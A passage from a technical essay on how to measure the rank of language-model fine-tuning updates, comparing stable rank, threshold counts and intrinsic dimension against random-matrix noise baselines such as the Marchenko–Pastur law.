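The first term is the original update with its columns unevenly rescaled, so its spectrum generally differs from that of $\Delta W$. The second term appears only if fine-tuning changed the gains. It can be large because the change in the gains multiplies the weights themselves. If every gain grows by 1%, this term is about 1% as large as the folded weight matrix. For comparison, the entire update of Qwen2.5-1.5B's instruct version is only 1.2% as large as its weights. A measurement on the unfolded matrices does not include this term, because the gains are stored in a separate vector.

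Which form a researcher measures can depend on the software. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, used to fold gains by default when it loaded a model. It also subtracted the mean from matrices that write to the token's representation, which removes one output direction. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that the library's new loader keeps the raw weights unless users ask for folding. Someone who moves a script from the old loader to the new one could get different stable ranks for the same pair of models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) folds the gains into every matrix that reads the representation before computing anything from the weights. That is reasonable for tracing how one layer affects another, but Altaf measured different matrices.

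Folding settles one arbitrary choice but leaves several others. In the MLP blocks of Llama-style models, an "up" matrix computes thousands of intermediate values, and a "down" matrix takes them as input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can multiply any row of the up matrix by a constant and divide the matching column of the down matrix by the same constant without changing the model's outputs. With a constant of 1,000, that row of the up matrix's update becomes a thousand times larger. If the rows started out similar in size, the update's stable rank is then close to 1.

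The same rescaling by a constant is possible in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block), both between its query and key matrices and between its value and output matrices. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a broader version, in which any invertible matrix can replace the constant. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, which limits the invertible matrices that work for the query and key pair but still allows constants.

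The stable ranks of two fine-tunes of the same base model could swap order if the model were written in another equally valid form, although both fine-tunes start from the same form and nobody would rescale a row by 1,000 in practice. Comparisons between model families are even less reliable, because the families may differ in how they distribute scale between neighbouring matrices.

Two copies of a model that give identical answers can also receive different updates from the same data if their weights are scaled differently. If we multiply a head's query weights by $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$, the gradient for the query weights shrinks by a factor of $c$. Plain gradient descent then takes steps $c$ times smaller on weights $c$ times larger, so each step changes them $c^2$ times less in relative terms. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimiser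 fully compensates for such rescalings.

Measuring the change in products of weight matrices avoids the problem of rescaling between factors. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, a head's behaviour depends only on its query matrix times its key matrix and its value matrix times its output matrix. Any rescaling between the two factors cancels in the product, so the change in the value–output product is better defined than the change in either factor. The strict rank of this change can reach twice the head's internal width, because it is the difference of two matrices whose ranks can each equal that width. The query–key product is less convenient in models that rotate queries and keys, because it then depends on the distance between the two tokens.

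### Splitting and joining matrices

Model files also differ in which weights they group into one matrix. Microsoft's Phi-3 closely resembles Llama, but Hugging Face, which maintains the most widely used library for open models, notes that Phi-3 fuses the query, key and value matrices into one matrix and the MLP's gate and up matrices into another. The layout can also change on loading. According to Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading*, Mixtral's files store the gate and up matrices separately, and the library joins them when it builds the model.

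Stable rank can rise when we delete a column, so splitting a matrix can change it too. The effect of joining matrices depends on whether they respond most strongly to the same inputs. If we stack three matrices with the 1,000 × 1,000 spectrum, as if they were query, key and value updates, their total energy is $3 \times 1{,}099 = 3{,}297$. If the strongest input direction is the same in all three, its energy in the joined matrix is 300, and stable rank is 11, as in each part. If the three strongest directions are perpendicular, each has an energy of $100 + 1 + 1 = 102$, because the other two parts also respond to it weakly. Stable rank is then $3{,}297/102 \approx 32$.

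In general, the stable rank of a joined matrix lies between the smallest of its parts' stable ranks and their sum. Ipsen and Saibaba give this result for blocks that share neither rows nor columns, and it also holds for stacked matrices. The joined matrix's stable rank also depends on the relative magnitudes of the parts. If the value update were a hundred times larger than the other two, the joined matrix would have almost the same stable rank as the value update.

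Altaf's SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how large the effect can be. The query matrix is 896 × 896, and the key and value matrices are each 128 × 896. Their stable ranks average 3.2%, 6.4% and 25.1% of the maximum, or about 29, 8 and 32 directions. A fused matrix could therefore average at most 69 directions, which is 7.7% of its maximum rank of 896, while the plain average of the three separate percentages is 11.6%. A fused model would look more concentrated than an unfused one even if training had changed both in the same way. The simplest remedy is to split fused matrices into their parts before measuring.

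With some optimisers, the split also affects training. Muon evens out the singular values of each step, so its steps depend on which weights it treats as one matrix. *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* compared treating all the query, key and value weights as one matrix with treating each head separately. For GPT-2 Small, suitable groups of heads gave a lower validation loss than either approach.

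### Small changes to the entries

So far the changes have been large or deliberate. For small ones, stable rank comes with a guarantee. Let $E$ be a change to the update, $k$ the strict rank of $E$, and $\epsilon = \|E\|_2 / \|\Delta W\|_2$ its strength relative to $\sigma_1$. For $\epsilon < 1$, Ipsen and Saibaba prove that

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{sr}(\Delta W)} - \sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{1+\epsilon} \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{sr}(\Delta W + E)} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{\text{sr}(\Delta W)} + \sqrt{k}\,\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

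The proof uses the fact that the square root of stable rank is the Frobenius norm divided by the spectral norm. Adding $E$ changes the spectral norm by at most $\|E\|_2$ and the Frobenius norm by at most $\|E\|_F$, which cannot exceed $\sqrt{k}\,\|E\|_2$. Dividing each extreme of the Frobenius norm by the opposite extreme of the spectral norm gives the two bounds. The square root of stable rank is therefore well conditioned, meaning that a small change in the matrix cannot change it greatly.

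The worked example has a stable rank of 10.99, and a rank-one change with $\epsilon = 0.01$ keeps it between 10.7 and 11.3. If a change with the same $\epsilon$ affects all 1,000 directions, the guaranteed range widens to between 8.8 and 13.5. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ makes the guarantee fairly weak for diffuse changes to wide matrices.

A threshold count can change greatly when the singular values barely change. For example, if $\sigma_1 = 10$ and the other 999 singular values rise from 0.0999 to 0.1001, the count at the 1% cutoff jumps from 1 to 1,000, while stable rank stays at 1.10 to two decimal places.

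The count is reliable when a clear gap separates the large singular values from the small ones and the cutoff lies in that gap. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010), a paper on fitting equations to imprecise data, includes the gap in its definition of numerical rank and states that the number is somewhat arbitrary without one. The singular values of fine-tuning updates tend to decline gradually, so there is usually no such gap. In real updates, only some of the values lie near the cutoff at any time, so the jumps are smaller than in this example.

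### Matrices of different widths and how to average them

Most papers reduce a model's hundreds of updates to one number. Before averaging, one has to choose between raw values and fractions of the maximum rank $r$. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B update, the query and value matrices have similar raw stable ranks, about 29 and 32, but their fractions are 3.2% and 25.1%, because the value matrix has only 128 rows. The value update therefore looks much more spread out than the query update when measured by fractions, but not when measured by raw values.

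Stable rank as a percentage of its maximum can also mislead when comparing models of different widths. If fine-tuning used ten equally strong directions whatever the model's size, its stable rank would be 1.1% of the maximum in a matrix of width 896 and 0.24% at width 4,096, so larger models would appear to have lower-rank updates. Raw stable rank grows with width if the spectrum keeps its shape, which would make larger models appear to have higher-rank updates. It's best to report both values, or at least to give the matrix shapes so that readers can convert between them.

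Altaf averages the fractions with equal weight for each matrix, which gives 9.7% for this update. The value matrices contribute 37% of that average, although they contain under 1% of the weights measured. Without them, the average would be 7.1%. Dividing the sum of the raw stable ranks by the sum of the maximum ranks gives 7.7%. All of these are valid, but a two-percentage-point difference between papers could come from the averaging alone. Averaging over layers hides much less variation here than averaging over matrix types. The four quarters of the network range from 9.1% to 10.3%, whereas the seven types range from 3.2% to 25.1%.

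Reporting a ratio also requires choosing how to average it. Altaf divides the mean for the updates by the mean for random matrices of the same shape, and reports that the updates are 4.5 times lower. Calculating how many times lower the updates are for each matrix type and then averaging gives 5.8, because this method gives more weight to the most concentrated types, such as the query matrices, which are nearly eight times lower. If the ratio is expressed as the update's share of the random value, the two methods almost agree, at 22% and 21%.

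## Comparing an update with random noise

Altaf's ratio of 4.5 compares an update with random matrices of the same shape. Every rank measure needs a noise baseline because even a matrix with no structure scores below the maximum. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about 250 and a 90% energy rank of about 510. An update of that shape that needs half of its directions to hold 90% of its energy is therefore about as concentrated as noise by the second measure.

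### The Marchenko–Pastur law

If a large $m \times n$ matrix is filled with independent random numbers that have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, its singular values come out nearly the same every time. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the distribution of these singular values in 1967. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026) state in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution* that the entries must be independent, share one variance and have a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions with very frequent extreme values. The entries don't have to be Gaussian.

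Let $\beta$ be the shorter side divided by the longer one, and measure singular values in units of $s$ times the square root of the longer side. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, give the density as

$$g(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x^2 - a^2)(b^2 - x^2)}}{\pi \beta x}, \qquad a = 1 - \sqrt{\beta}, \quad b = 1 + \sqrt{\beta}.$$

The singular values fill the range from $a$ to $b$, which researchers call the bulk. For a square matrix, $\beta = 1$ and the density simplifies to a quarter-circle shape, $\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4 - x^2}$ between 0 and 2. Many singular values are small, and few are near the top of the range.

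In ordinary units, the upper edge of the bulk is $s(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$. A rough argument explains the two terms. Any input of length 1 chosen in advance produces an output with $m$ independent entries of variance $s^2$, so the output's length is about $s\sqrt{m}$. But $\sigma_1$ is the largest output length over all inputs of length 1, and choosing the best input from $n$ dimensions adds about $s\sqrt{n}$.

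The stable rank of noise follows directly. Each of the $mn$ entries contributes $s^2$ to the energy on average, so

$$\text{sr} \approx \frac{mn\,s^2}{s^2(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2} = \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}.$$

For pure noise, the stable rank as a fraction of the maximum rank is $1/(1+\sqrt{\beta})^2$, where $\beta$ is the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer side. This fraction depends only on the matrix's shape, not on the noise level. It is a quarter for square matrices and about 0.49 for the 4,864 × 896 matrices in the MLP blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Because pure noise gives a fraction about twice as high in these MLP matrices as in a square attention matrix, comparing the raw percentages of the two types will show a difference that has nothing to do with training.

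Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initialisations of that model. The square matrices gave 0.251 and 0.252, the MLP matrices gave 0.492 and 0.493, and the 128 × 896 key and value matrices, for which the formula predicts 0.527, gave 0.536 and 0.535. All are slightly above the prediction, as expected, because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix tends to fall a little short of the edge. The Tracy–Widom distribution describes how this singular value varies, and Nishikawa and colleagues use the distribution to adjust the edge. At a width of 1,000, the adjustment is well under 1%.

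### One signal in a thousand directions of noise

The measures differ most in how they react when noise contains something real. Take a 1,000 × 1,000 update that consists of one meaningful direction plus noise:

$$\Delta W = \theta\, s\sqrt{n}\; u v^\top + G$$

Here $G$ is the noise and $\theta$ is the signal strength in units of $s\sqrt{n}$. In these units, the largest singular value of the noise alone is 2.

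Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that such a signal becomes detectable abruptly as it grows. For square noise the threshold is $\theta = 1$. Below it, the largest singular value of the sum stays at 2, as it would without the signal, and its singular vectors are almost perpendicular to $u$ and $v$. Above it, the largest singular value leaves the bulk and moves to $\theta + 1/\theta$. A signal in square noise can therefore be detected once it is half as strong as the strongest noise direction. Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) gives the threshold for an $m \times n$ matrix as $s(mn)^{1/4}$ in ordinary units.

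Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, illustrate this with a 100 × 100 matrix that contains signals of strength 1.7 and 2.5. The corresponding observed singular values are about 2.3 and 2.9, both above the bulk. The directions are less accurate than the strengths might suggest. For a signal of strength $\theta$ in a square noise matrix, the squared cosine between the observed and true singular vectors is $1 - 1/\theta^2$, or only 0.65 for the weaker signal and 0.84 for the stronger one.

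The noise has an energy of $n$ in our units and the signal adds $\theta^2$, which gives the stable rank above the threshold:

$$\text{sr} = \frac{n + \theta^2}{(\theta + 1/\theta)^2}$$

At $\theta = 5$ this is $1{,}025/27.04 \approx 38$, and at $\theta = 30$ it is $1{,}900/902 \approx 2.1$. The threshold count depends on the share of the quarter circle below 1% of $\sigma_1$. The cutoff is 0.02 for pure noise, 0.052 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.30 at $\theta = 30$, so about 1.3%, 3.3% and 19% of the noise directions fall below it. The same density gives approximate values for the other measures.

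| Measure | Noise, or $\theta < 1$ | $\theta = 5$ | $\theta = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, $t = 0.01$ | 987 | 967 | 810 |
| eRank ($\gamma = 1$) | 805 | 801 | 743 |
| 90% energy rank | 510 | 506 | 397 |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 386 | 4.4 |
| Stable rank | 250 | 38 | 2.1 |
| Singular values above the noise edge | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At $\theta = 5$ the signal is easy to find. The top singular vector matches it with a squared cosine of 0.96, although the signal contributes only 2.4% of the energy. The threshold count, eRank and the energy rank all change by 2% or less, so a researcher who looked only at them would mistake this matrix for noise. At $\theta = 30$ the signal provides 47% of the energy, but the threshold count is still 810. The count fell by 177 only because the cutoff rose with $\sigma_1$, and the directions that dropped out are as strong as before.

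Stable rank responds strongly, but it doesn't measure the number of signals. It is 38 in one case and 2.1 in the other, although both matrices contain exactly one signal. Only the measure in the last row of the table gives the correct number. Below the threshold, the measures in all six rows fail to detect the signal, which has at most 0.1% of the energy there.

### From a random matrix to a baseline

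In practice one draws a Gaussian matrix of the same shape for every weight matrix, computes the same measure on it, and reports both values. Altaf summarises the comparison as a gap,

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean over the updates}}{\text{mean over the random matrices}},$$

which is 0 if the update looks like noise and approaches 1 if it is far more concentrated. The size of the random matrix doesn't matter here, because the five measures ignore scale. One draw per matrix is usually enough, since the singular values hardly vary between draws.

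Counting the singular values above the noise edge does require a scale. The simplest choice is to give the noise the same energy as the update, so that $s = \|\Delta W\|_F/\sqrt{mn}$. A direction then exceeds the edge if its energy share satisfies

$$p_i > \frac{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}{mn},$$

and the right-hand side is just one divided by the stable rank of noise. For an 896 × 896 matrix the limit is 0.45% of the energy.

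By this test, the updates of all thirteen released models that Altaf measured contain real structure. The instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has the fewest directions above the edge, 22 per matrix on average, and Qwen3-8B has the most, 243. That Qwen2.5-0.5B model's matrices have an average maximum rank of 677, so about 3% of its directions are above the edge, whereas 99% pass the 1% cutoff of the threshold count.

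Psychologists have used a similar test, called parallel analysis, since John Horn proposed it in 1965. To decide how many underlying factors to keep, they run the same analysis on random data and keep only the factors that are stronger than those from the random data.

Matching the total energy puts the edge too high because it counts the signals' energy as noise. Suppose the worked example contains a second signal with $\theta = 2$ alongside the one with $\theta = 30$. The second signal appears at 2.5, well above the true edge of 2. But the two signals raise the total energy from 1,000 to 1,904, which raises the estimated edge to 2.76, so the second signal is not counted. Altaf's counts are probably too low for the same reason.

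Gavish and Donoho avoid this by estimating the noise from the median singular value, which a few strong signals barely affect. They also address a slightly different problem. Their aim is to reconstruct the signal as accurately as possible, and a direction can be detectable without being worth keeping. Dropping a direction of strength $\theta$ costs a squared error of $\theta^2$. Keeping it means accepting the wrong strength, $\theta + 1/\theta$, and slightly wrong vectors:

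$$\Big(\theta + \frac{1}{\theta}\Big)^2 + \theta^2 - 2\theta\Big(\theta+\frac{1}{\theta}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\theta^2}\Big) = 2 + \frac{3}{\theta^2}$$

The two errors are equal when $\theta^2 = 3$. A signal of that strength appears at a singular value of $\sqrt{3} + 1/\sqrt{3} = 4/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.309$, which is the cutoff in the title of Gavish and Donoho's paper. If we don't know the noise level, the equivalent cutoff for square matrices is 2.858 times the median singular value. The noise edge is thus better for deciding whether a direction is real, and the Gavish–Donoho cutoff is better for building a truncated update.

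In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each, and then deleted every direction of the updates that fell below this cutoff. In one 8,192 × 3,072 matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the cutoff. On the tasks they had trained for, the truncated models averaged 97% of the fully fine-tuned models' performance. On other benchmarks, they recovered about 81% of the performance lost during fine-tuning.

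Abro and Tahir conclude that the discarded part is essentially random noise, but their results support a weaker claim. The 97% figure is a share of the final score, not of the improvement. If fine-tuning raised a score from 70 to 80, a truncated model that kept 97% of the final score would score 77.6, losing about a quarter of the gain. On benchmarks that had improved as a side effect of fine-tuning, truncation did lose about a quarter of the improvement, so the discarded directions must have contained something useful.

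The spectrum also differs slightly from the noise model. Abro and Tahir report a 94.0% match between the discarded part and the Marchenko–Pastur law, which means that the two cumulative distributions differ by at most 6 percentage points. A random matrix this large, with independent entries of equal variance, would differ from the law by only a small fraction of one point, so the discarded part resembles noise but is clearly distinguishable from it.

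Estimates of the noise level can also disagree when the fit is imperfect. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two established estimators on whole weight matrices from small image classifiers. For one layer with 1,024 singular values, the estimators gave counts of 226 and 260 above the edge. The quality of the fit can also vary a lot within a model. Berlyand and colleagues show two matrices from the same vision transformer, one with 99.7% of its singular values in the fitted bulk and the other with 73%. A paper that reports a count above the edge should therefore include the method used to estimate the noise and, preferably, a plot of the fitted curve over the spectrum.

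### Two early comparisons that disagreed

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023), in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*, compared updates with noise because they wanted to store fine-tuned models in less space. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, on standard language-understanding tasks and plotted the singular values of the updates as fractions of the largest, next to those of the original weights and a Marchenko–Pastur curve. The updates' singular values fell off much faster than either. The squares of these fractions add up to the stable rank, so it can be calculated from such a plot.

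The concentration helped with storage, but the weak directions still contributed to the score. Keeping only the top eight directions of each update reduced the average score from 89.4 to 86.2, and it took 256 directions to reach 89.1.

A year later, Biderman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and examined a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix. It took about 2,000 directions to capture 90% of the energy in either the original or the fine-tuned weights, and the update had a similar spectrum. They suggested that the fine-tuned spectrum was unremarkable, since adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix would produce a similar one.

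The evidence given for the comparison with noise was a simulation that took a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix and added a second one a tenth as strong. The sum of two independent Gaussian matrices is also Gaussian, here with entries about 0.5% larger, so its spectrum had to look the same. The simulation used no real weights, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning changes them.

The choice of measure also affects this comparison. The 90% energy rank of a square random matrix is 51% of the maximum, or about 2,090 out of 4,096, so Biderman and colleagues' value of about 2,000 is close to noise. But the energy rank was also close to noise in the worked example at $\theta = 5$, where one direction was far stronger than the rest. A value of about 2,000 therefore shows that most of the energy is spread widely, but not whether a few directions are much stronger than they would be in noise.

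The missing baseline also affects the paper's finding that updates to MLP matrices have higher ranks than updates to attention matrices. Llama-2-7B's MLP matrices are 4,096 by 11,008, and random matrices of that shape have a 90% energy rank of about 2,900. That is about 800 higher than for random matrices shaped like the attention matrices, so shape alone would produce a gap. Training may have widened or narrowed it, but we can only tell by comparing each type of update with its own baseline.

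### The gap, measure by measure

Altaf's first impression was much the same as that of Biderman and colleagues. The threshold count was 97% for the SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 99.6% for the difference between two random initialisations, so the update seemed to be almost noise. The other measures, computed from the same singular values, gave quite different results. The table shows the average of each measure over all 168 matrices as a fraction of the maximum rank, with the original pretrained weights for comparison.

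| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap to noise | Pretrained weights | Gap to pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, $t = 0.01$ | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 | 0.3% |
| eRank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 | 4% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 | 8% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 | 29% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 | 46% |

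The same update scores 2% or 78% below random noise, depending on the measure. Altaf computed 95% intervals for this gap by repeatedly resampling whole layers, and the interval excludes zero for all five measures, so even the 2% gap is real. But a reader who sees only "97% of full rank" can't tell that noise would have scored 99.6%.

Raising the cutoff to 10% of $\sigma_1$ widens the threshold count's gap between update and noise from 2% to 18%, and for SmolLM2-360M the gap at that cutoff is 52%. The noise value changes little, staying at 0.964, because only square random matrices have singular values close to zero, while many of the updates' directions fall below the higher cutoff. The noise value is therefore useful for choosing a cutoff as well as for interpreting the result.

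Altaf notes that the gap would grow down the table for any spectrum with a heavier top end than noise, so this growth is no more a discovery than the order of the raw values. A bigger gap also doesn't make stable rank the best measure, because the measures have different ranges. A gap is most informative when compared with another update's gap on the same measure. For example, the SFT update of SmolLM2-360M is 93% below noise in stable rank, so it is considerably more concentrated than the Qwen update by that standard.

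The baseline also helps when comparing matrix types. Value updates have nearly eight times the stable rank of query updates, but part of this difference is due to shape, because the stable rank of noise is 53.5% of the maximum for value matrices and 25.2% for query matrices. Relative to noise, the value updates are at 47% and the query updates at 13%. This reduces the ratio to less than four, but most of the original difference evidently comes from training.

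### Which random matrix to compare with

A Gaussian matrix is the obvious null (the reference case in which there is nothing to find). Altaf also used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which has the advantage of reproducing the scale the developers chose for each layer. The choice hardly matters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the stable rank is 0.436 for the pair of initialisations and 0.434 for Gaussian matrices. This is convenient because few developers publish their initial weights.

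Both of these nulls assume that all entries of a matrix have the same variance, but real updates can violate this without containing a coordinated change. If one column of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent noise is made ten times as noisy as the others, it has a hundred times the energy of any other column. It then forms a strong direction of its own, and the stable rank falls from 250 to about 11. Something similar could happen in a real update if a few input coordinates were much larger than the rest, because they would receive larger gradients. Rounding error also adds noise whose size differs between entries. A stricter null would draw Gaussian entries with the same row and column variances as the update. If the update is still far more concentrated than this null, uneven scale does not explain the difference.

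A third option keeps the update's singular values and replaces its singular vectors with random ones. Every rank measure gives the same value for both updates, so the randomized one cannot serve as a baseline, but it can be used to test behaviour. Altaf applied this method to Qwen3-0.6B, whose base version solves 59.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The real post-training update turns it into an instruct model that solves 64.5% in its own chat format. The randomized update reduces the base model's score to 5.8%, about as low as Gaussian updates of the same size do (4.1% and 4.8%). Two updates can therefore have the same rank by every measure even when one produces a working assistant and the other breaks the model.

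The pretrained weights are a harder reference than noise because training has already given them structure. The SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B is 46% below them by stable rank and level with them by the threshold count. In the MLP block's down matrices, however, the update scores slightly higher by stable rank, at 0.139 compared with 0.135 for the weights. The pretrained weights are also not a null in the strict sense, because they come from a different and much longer training process. Comparing an update with them only shows whether it is unusually concentrated compared with the matrix it modifies.

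An update must differ from Gaussian noise to support any claim that it has structure, but this difference is weak evidence for anything more specific. The null hypothesis assumes that all entries are independent and equally variable, which no one expects of a trained network. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token, and each is the outer product of an error signal and the input that the weight matrix received. Inputs to a layer tend to share some components, so the rank-one matrices partly align, and almost any training data should produce a few strong directions.

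The difference between two checkpoints can have a much lower stable rank than random noise even when neither was fine-tuned from the other. Altaf subtracted one OLMo 2 checkpoint from another that turned out to be unrelated to it. The result had a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for noise. Subtracting two trained matrices gives a gap of this size from noise, whatever their relationship. Claims about the effect of a particular kind of training therefore require a comparison with matched fine-tunes on other data.

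An update that doesn't stand out from random noise may still contain a learned signal. The signal may be too weak to cross the detection threshold. Also, the theory behind that threshold covers only a few signals that are independent of the noise, whereas training produces signal and noise together. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) solves a simplified model of training in which a learned signal may never leave the bulk, or may leave it and later return as the model begins to fit noise in its data. In this model, the number of directions above the edge depends on when training stopped.

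A change can also be too widely spread to produce separate outliers. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) finds that tasks with very many possible outputs, including language-model pretraining, can reshape the whole bulk instead of adding a few strong directions. Counting singular values above the edge would miss much of that structure. If fine-tuning does the same, the count is a lower limit on how many directions matter. In that case, plotting the full spectrum over the Marchenko–Pastur curve is a better check than counting.

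## Intrinsic dimension: how few trainable parameters are enough

Intrinsic dimension describes a task, whereas the earlier measures describe an existing update. It is the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach a set share of full performance, and finding it requires training the model many times.

### Training in a random subspace

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with a toy problem. A solution is a list of 1,000 numbers in which the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on, up to 10 for the last hundred. These ten requirements leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution without breaking any of them. The intrinsic dimension is the remainder, $1{,}000 - 990 = 10$, which mathematicians call the codimension of the set of solutions.

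Nobody can work out the full set of solutions for a neural network, so Li and colleagues probe it with random slices. They put all $D$ weights into one long vector $\theta$ and write

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz .$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the starting weights and $P$ is a fixed $D \times d$ random matrix. Training changes only the vector $z$, which has $d$ entries and starts at zero. Changing any entry of $z$ shifts every weight in the network, in a random pattern specific to that entry. In the toy problem, a random slice with ten dimensions almost surely meets the set of solutions and one with nine almost surely misses it, so repeating the training with increasing $d$ gives the right answer, ten.

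Real networks improve gradually as $d$ grows, so one has to choose a cutoff. Li and colleagues first tried to match ordinary training exactly, but the resulting $d$ varied widely because it was sensitive to tiny changes in accuracy. They settled on the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of ordinary training's performance.

On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed $d = 750$. A convolutional network, whose design exploits the local structure of images, had 44,426 weights and needed $d = 290$. Across twenty fully connected networks, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, while the number of weights varied by a factor of 24.

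*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For a flat set of solutions, this equals the codimension. The paper also proves that any bounded set gets the maximum value, $D$, because a random plane always has some chance of missing it. Even a ball so large that nearly every random starting point lies inside it would count as maximally hard. A usable definition therefore needs some tolerance, and the paper suggests accepting near-solutions or a probability slightly below one. The chosen cutoff is part of the definition, so an intrinsic dimension reported without it is incomplete.

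### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as $\theta_0$. Storing an ordinary random $P$ with 1,000 columns for RoBERTa-Large would have taken 1.42 terabytes, so they used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies by a structured random matrix without storing it. In one variant, each layer also had its own scale factor, which counted as one of the $d$ numbers.

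In their two main tasks, the model judges whether two texts are paraphrases. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 training pairs of questions. For each model and task, they tried 100 values of $d$ between 10 and 10,000, with a small search over learning rates. With the layer scale factors, RoBERTa-Large needed 207 parameters for MRPC and 774 for QQP. The older and smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030.

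They also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell as pretraining went on, and stayed higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. Across released models, larger ones tended to need fewer parameters. Size made almost no difference in the MNIST result, but those networks had no pretraining.

The 90% cutoff is more lenient than it sounds. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a model that labels every pair a paraphrase scores 68%. If full fine-tuning scores 90%, the cutoff is 81%. Reaching it with 207 parameters then gives 13 of the 22 points, or about three fifths, of full fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline.

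### Why this is not a rank

In a random subspace, the update to a single weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j P_j ,$$

where $P_j$ contains the entries of column $j$ of $P$ that belong to that matrix, arranged in the same shape. If $P$ is Gaussian, each $P_j$ has full rank with probability one, so even $d = 1$ produces a full-rank update.

The softer measures are high too. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has $d = 200$, random entries with standard deviation 1, and $z$ of length 1. If $z$ were chosen in advance, $\sigma_1$ would be about $64 + 64 = 128$, the same as for pure noise. Training $z$ to favour one direction can raise $\sigma_1$ by at most about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$, to 142, and training can lower the Frobenius norm from 4,096 to about 4,082 at most. The stable rank is therefore at least about $(4{,}082/142)^2 \approx 825$, compared with 1,024 for pure noise, so an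 update with only 200 learned numbers could solve the task and still look much like noise.

A low-rank update, on the other hand, can have many free parameters. To count them for an $m \times n$ matrix of rank $k$, choose $k$ independent rows freely, which takes $kn$ numbers. Each of the other $m - k$ rows must be a combination of these, which takes $k$ coefficients per row. The total is

$$kn + k(m-k) = k(m+n-k).$$

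For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the formula gives 8,191 parameters at rank one and 65,472 at rank eight. At $k = 4{,}096$ it gives 16,777,216, which correctly equals the number of entries. LoRA with a rank cap of one trains 8,192 numbers per matrix of this size, one more than necessary, because multiplying $B$ by a constant and dividing $A$ by it leaves their product unchanged.

Intrinsic dimension also measures how many trainable parameters some successful training run needs, whereas a rank describes a given update. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged this gap when they derived a bound on how well a fine-tuned model generalises. The bound is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ training examples, but it holds only for models trained inside the subspace, and they noted that no one had proved that ordinary training stays in one. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*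 (2026) points out that the method neither identifies a sparse subset of parameters nor makes the finished model smaller.

A low intrinsic dimension means that one solution has a short description. Anyone with the pretrained model can rebuild the MRPC classifier from a random seed and 207 numbers, which take 828 bytes at 32 bits each. Intrinsic dimension is therefore related to the program length that Vergara-Browne and colleagues use to define superficial alignment.

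### Very small updates since 2025

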